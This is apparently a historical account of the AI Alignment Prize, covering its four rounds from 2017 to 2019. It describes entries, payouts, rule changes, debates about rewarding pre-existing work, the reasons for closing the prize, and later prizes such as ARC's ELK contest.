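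The organizers also decided against publishing a list of all the entries. A reader who asked for links was told that much of the prize's value came from "restricting our signal boost to only winners". Researchers have limited attention, and recommending 40 pieces would direct less of it to the best six. Another reader proposed publishing both lists, clearly labelled, so that people could decide for themselves which entries deserved further work. The losing entries were still public, since the rules required entrants to publish their work, but anyone who wanted to check the judges' choices would have had to find about half of the entries without a link.

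### Garrabrant's account of what the prize changed

In the comments on the results, a reader asked whether the winning work would have appeared anyway and how much the money had mattered. Garrabrant doubted that he would have finished his post without the prize. He also thought that writing it had "jump started" him into writing publicly and had led to the posts he had written since. He entered the second round too, and by its end he had four more posts to choose from.

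Garrabrant had already thanked the organizers when he submitted the post, for motivating him to write something he had been putting off. Those thanks are less likely to be biased than what he said after winning $5,000, because he did not yet know the outcome. He did not answer the question about money, so the deadline or the prospect of an audience may have mattered more to him than the prize money.

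Garrabrant had already published much of the underlying idea in October, so the contest did not produce it, but the contest does seem to have produced a clearer and fuller version that others could build on. David Manheim worked with him to formalize it, and within a few months they published the result as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Manheim explained that they left out the discussion of AI partly because they found it difficult to agree on and partly because he wanted the paper to be useful in other fields.

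Other entrants described a similar history. Cook, who did not win, had been thinking about his idea for several months when the contest prompted him to refine it and write it down. Mennen recalled having his idea about learning an agent's goals at a summer programme in 2017, before the prize existed, but did not say whether the contest led him to publish it.

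## Money and rules in the later rounds, 2018 to 2019

In the post that named the first winners, Mowshowitz and colleagues also opened a second round and doubled the promised pool to $10,000. The pool they promised stayed the same until the contest closed, and the judges awarded more than that in two of the three remaining rounds. Over the same period, the number of entries fell by about three quarters.

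### What the four rounds paid

| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Pool promised | Paid | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 January to 31 March 2018 | 37 | at least $10,000 | $15,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 | at least $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | at least $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 |

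The payments add up to

$15,000 + $15,000 + $10,000 + $20,000 = $60,000.

The summary page on LessWrong gives the total as $50,000 and then lists the same four amounts, so the mistake is in the addition. According to the page's edit history, the first full version already had the wrong total. Later editors corrected the spelling in that sentence but not the total.

Two of the 17 prizes went to pairs of authors, and three people won more than once, so 14 people shared the money. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each won in three rounds, and Alexander Turner, a student who first entered while working on molecule design, won in two. Prizes to these three, alone or with a coauthor, totaled $38,000.

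The entry counts are less exact than the payments. For the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted 12 participants, some of whom submitted several pieces, and the earlier totals may be based on a different method. This could explain a little of the drop from 37 to 12, but the organizers treated the decline as real.

### Who paid

The organizers named Christiano as the funder in all four rounds and never named anyone else. If he paid for everything, the contest cost him half of what he had budgeted for research grants in 2017.

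At least one reader wanted to contribute and asked, in a comment on the second-round results, whether there was a tax-advantaged way to do it, such as a donation to MIRI earmarked for prizes. American donors can usually deduct a gift to a charity like MIRI, but not one to private individuals running a contest. The idea seems to have gone no further.

Christiano was also paying for a second contest by then. In *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), he offered $10,000, separate from the $60,000, for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment was doomed. The approach centred on iterated amplification, in which a person works with copies of an AI to do better than either could alone, and a new AI then learns to imitate the result. Many people favoured this approach or something like it, so he wanted to hear about fatal problems as early as possible. LessWrong's *Bounties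 (closed)* dates the offer to 8 March 2018, and entries were due on 20 April, so the two contests overlapped.

The same list includes a $15,000 challenge on avoiding an AI race, which the company GoodAI had announced that January. Somebody with an idea about alignment or AI strategy therefore had three contests to choose from in early 2018. The AI Alignment Prize may have lost a few entries to the other two, though no one in the discussions gave this as a reason for not entering.

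### What changed in the rules

For the second round, the organizers doubled every minimum. First place would now receive at least $5,000, second place $2,000 and any other winning place $1,000. They also described the $10,000 pool as a minimum and no longer limited the number of winners, so the rules allowed them to pay more. They eventually paid $5,000, $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. First and fifth place received exactly the minimum, and the $5,000 beyond the $10,000 minimum went to second, third and fourth place.

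Few people seem to have noticed the larger pool at first. On 12 March 2018, with less than three weeks left, Mowshowitz posted a reminder on his blog and on LessWrong. He wrote that entries were "running behind the pace from the first round" and that a second contest risked being less exciting than the first. He admitted that the organizers had not made it clear enough that the contest was continuing with more money. They had announced the new round at the end of a post that was mostly about the first round's winners.

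Mowshowitz asked readers to repost the reminder. He also mentioned Christiano's other prize but at first left out the words "is doomed", so a commenter could not tell what Christiano was paying for. The second round ended with 37 entries, close to the first round's total. The reminder may have helped, but people also tend to enter contests just before the deadline, which alone could explain the recovery.

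For the third round, the organizers changed the date rule to accept anything posted since 1 January 2018 that the author had not already submitted. This closed a two-week gap, because work posted between 1 and 14 January had been too late for the first round and too early for the second. It also helped people who had published something in February, for example, but did not hear about the contest until May. The round opened in April and could not have prompted posts written before then, so the change moved the contest further towards rewarding good work after the fact.

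Only 12 people took part in the third round. Mowshowitz and Slepnev suggested that two and a half months might be too short, and they kept the fourth round open for five and a half. They also limited each participant to one entry, which could have several parts, so entrants had to choose their best work themselves. In the third round, one person had submitted three posts and invited the judges to reward "whichever subset" they most wanted to publicize. Another had sent three strategy texts, on failure simulations, robot taxes and human self-sufficiency.

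The fourth round was longer but did not bring more entries. The contest attracted about 20 entries a month in the first round, 15 in the second, 5 in the third and fewer than 2 in the fourth.

### Paying for work already under way

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won first prize in the second round for *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners*, a detailed survey of the ways a reward-seeking agent can end up misaligned. A reader objected that the 67-page paper had obviously been in progress before the round opened, and asked why it should be rewarded if the aim was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened.

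The reply almost certainly came from Christiano, since its writer said that under a stricter rule "I'd have the money rather than some researcher". He wanted a world where people who did good alignment work could count on being paid for it, and saving money on work that would have been done anyway would not achieve that. He also thought a test for counterfactual impact would create bad incentives. Winners would have to make it look plausible that the prize had caused their work, which would make the truth harder to find. He already wished there were less social pressure of that kind.

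Another commenter compared the question to training forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Someone who says "30%" every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A better target is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, because it rewards knowledge as well as calibration. Poor calibration then shows where to improve. By analogy, judges should reward the quality of the work and use counterfactual impact only to check how the prize is doing.

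A third argument was that if the prize was meant to raise the prestige of alignment research, people had to trust that the judges chose the most useful work, and the winners' motives did not matter. Everitt gave this some support when he thanked the organizers and said the recognition mattered more than the money.

The critic accepted much of this but still thought the 67-page paper was far over the line. One of the organizers replied that the rules drew no such line and asked how to phrase one. The critic preferred to leave the matter to the judges' discretion, because entrants would start optimizing for a written rule. But Christiano, the final judge, had just explained why he would not use his discretion that way.

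### Testimony from 2019

The argument resumed in the comments on the fourth-round results. Kosoy, who had won $7,500 in the third round for an essay setting out a research agenda, wrote that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. Like Garrabrant after the first round, Kosoy already worked in the field, and the contest prompted her to explain her ideas.

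Others reported no such effect. One person had considered writing more to win the money but had not done it. Another had stopped paying attention because the winners seemed to be established people who would have done the work anyway. This commenter felt that after the first round the organizers were simply paying for the best recent work on alignment. A third person had the same impression.

A commenter who worked on LessWrong said that none of the winners seemed to have had a full-time project outside alignment. He had stayed out of the contest because he expected to need about a month to write something good enough. Turner replied that he had been an exception and had developed his third-round idea in his spare time, for perhaps five to ten hours a week, alongside coursework and research on molecule design. The idea, called whitelisting, was to limit an AI's side effects by letting it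 make only approved kinds of change to the world.

Turner is the contest's best example of a newcomer who succeeded, but he did not credit the prize with getting him started. He had developed whitelisting for his application to CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and extended it for a statistics course. The contest may have encouraged him to continue, and it brought him some recognition. CHAI (2019) announced his fourth-round win on its website and called him one of two winners, but he was one of two first-prize winners, and others also won prizes.

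One commenter thought everybody was asking too much of a contest that had run for little more than a year. The commenter argued that if a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research, the early prizes will go to established researchers, and others will work to reach that level only once they believe the money will still be there when they finish. The commenter therefore wanted funders to commit in advance to running a prize for a long time, while acknowledging that this was expensive "in terms of both money and trust". The organizers instead announced each round only when the last one ended, so nobody could start a year-long project confident that there would be a contest to enter.

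### Why the contest closed

The closing announcement is dated 20 January 2019 on LessWrong. Mowshowitz and colleagues wrote that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but that participation had slowed from round to round and the prize was not worth continuing "in its current form".

Slepnev explained in the comments that he had suggested cancelling the prize and the others had agreed. He thought it offered too little money and too little prestige. In his view, nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and although a much larger sum might attract more people, he expected most of their entries to be bad. He considered prestige a stronger incentive, but it depended on participation, so a drop in participation would lead to further drops. His main reason, he said, was that it was "not fun to work on a project without growth", even for an important cause, and he had no good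 ideas for restoring growth.

Wei Dai, who had just won $2,500, questioned nearly all of this. He thought novelty had helped the first two rounds and that the last two looked like a reasonable steady level for a prize of that size. The decline in entries should stop above zero, he argued, because each entrant's chance of winning would rise as entries fell. If a round ever produced nothing worth rewarding, the organizers could cancel then and lose very little.

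The figures partly support both Slepnev, who wanted growth, and Dai, who was asking whether the results justified the money. The ratio of prizes to entries rose from about 15% in the first round to 40% in the fourth, and the average payment per entry rose from about $375 to $2,000, yet participation did not recover. That counts against Dai's mechanism, but the fall from 12 to 10 was small, and four rounds are too few to show whether it would have continued. The judges also paid more in the fourth round than in any other, so they evidently still had enough good work to reward despite the smaller field.

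Dai also suggested that organizers accept nominations, so that authors did not have to put themselves forward. He also suggested running one prize for prestige and another for people without funding, subtracting any salary or grant the winner had already received for the work. The second prize would have no rounds and would pay whenever a piece of work passed a subjective threshold. If such prizes gave out enough money regularly, a productive researcher might be able to live on them. Slepnev and his colleagues had never tested anything on that scale.

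Money may not have been the main constraint. One commenter, apparently someone involved in the contest, still considered the prize a good use of money and said the main burden was time. Dai asked whose time, but got no answer.

By the end of the discussion, Slepnev had concluded that rewarding the best work was not the best use of the money after all. He thought beginners needed gradual rewards rather than a high-stakes competition, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might suit them better. Others pointed out that experienced mentors were already scarce and that paying them would not give them more time. Kosoy offered to mentor for about four hours a week.

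Mowshowitz promised a review of the lessons he had learned and told readers to pester him if he had not written it within a month. Dai reminded him twelve hours before the month was up, and more reminders followed. Someone later looked through his posts, found no review and asked whether he had published it. Nobody replied, and LessWrong lists no such review among the posts about the prize, so he probably never finished it.

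In the autumn of 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours studying whether somebody should run a very large alignment prize. One gap the researcher identified was information for funders about how well earlier safety prizes had worked. The researcher also cited a review by colleagues that found only a weak correlation between large cash prizes and prestige. That finding supports Slepnev's doubt that more money would have solved the problem.

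### Later prizes

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which ran a much larger contest in early 2022. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of how to train an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy. The organizers had already published a long description of the problem, with examples of possible strategies, and they looked for counterexamples to each proposal. This still required judgement, but entrants knew much more about what they had to do than entrants to the AI Alignment Prize had.

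The contest drew 197 proposals in less than two months. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. That is about $1,400 per proposal, less than the AI Alignment Prize paid per entry in its last round, so better average pay cannot explain the difference in turnout. The well-defined problem, the larger advertised prizes and the growth of the field since 2018 probably helped. The organizers found several new ideas among the proposals, but most explored approaches they had already considered.

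In an undated essay that seems to be from 2026, OscarD still sees a place for prizes that rely on judgement, such as an annual award for the best alignment paper. OscarD's main reservation is that judging takes a lot of effort and may be a poor use of experts' time. OscarD suggests limiting such awards to people outside the leading AI companies, who are more likely to care about the cash, and adds that funders who pay later may be able to use advanced AI to help judge.
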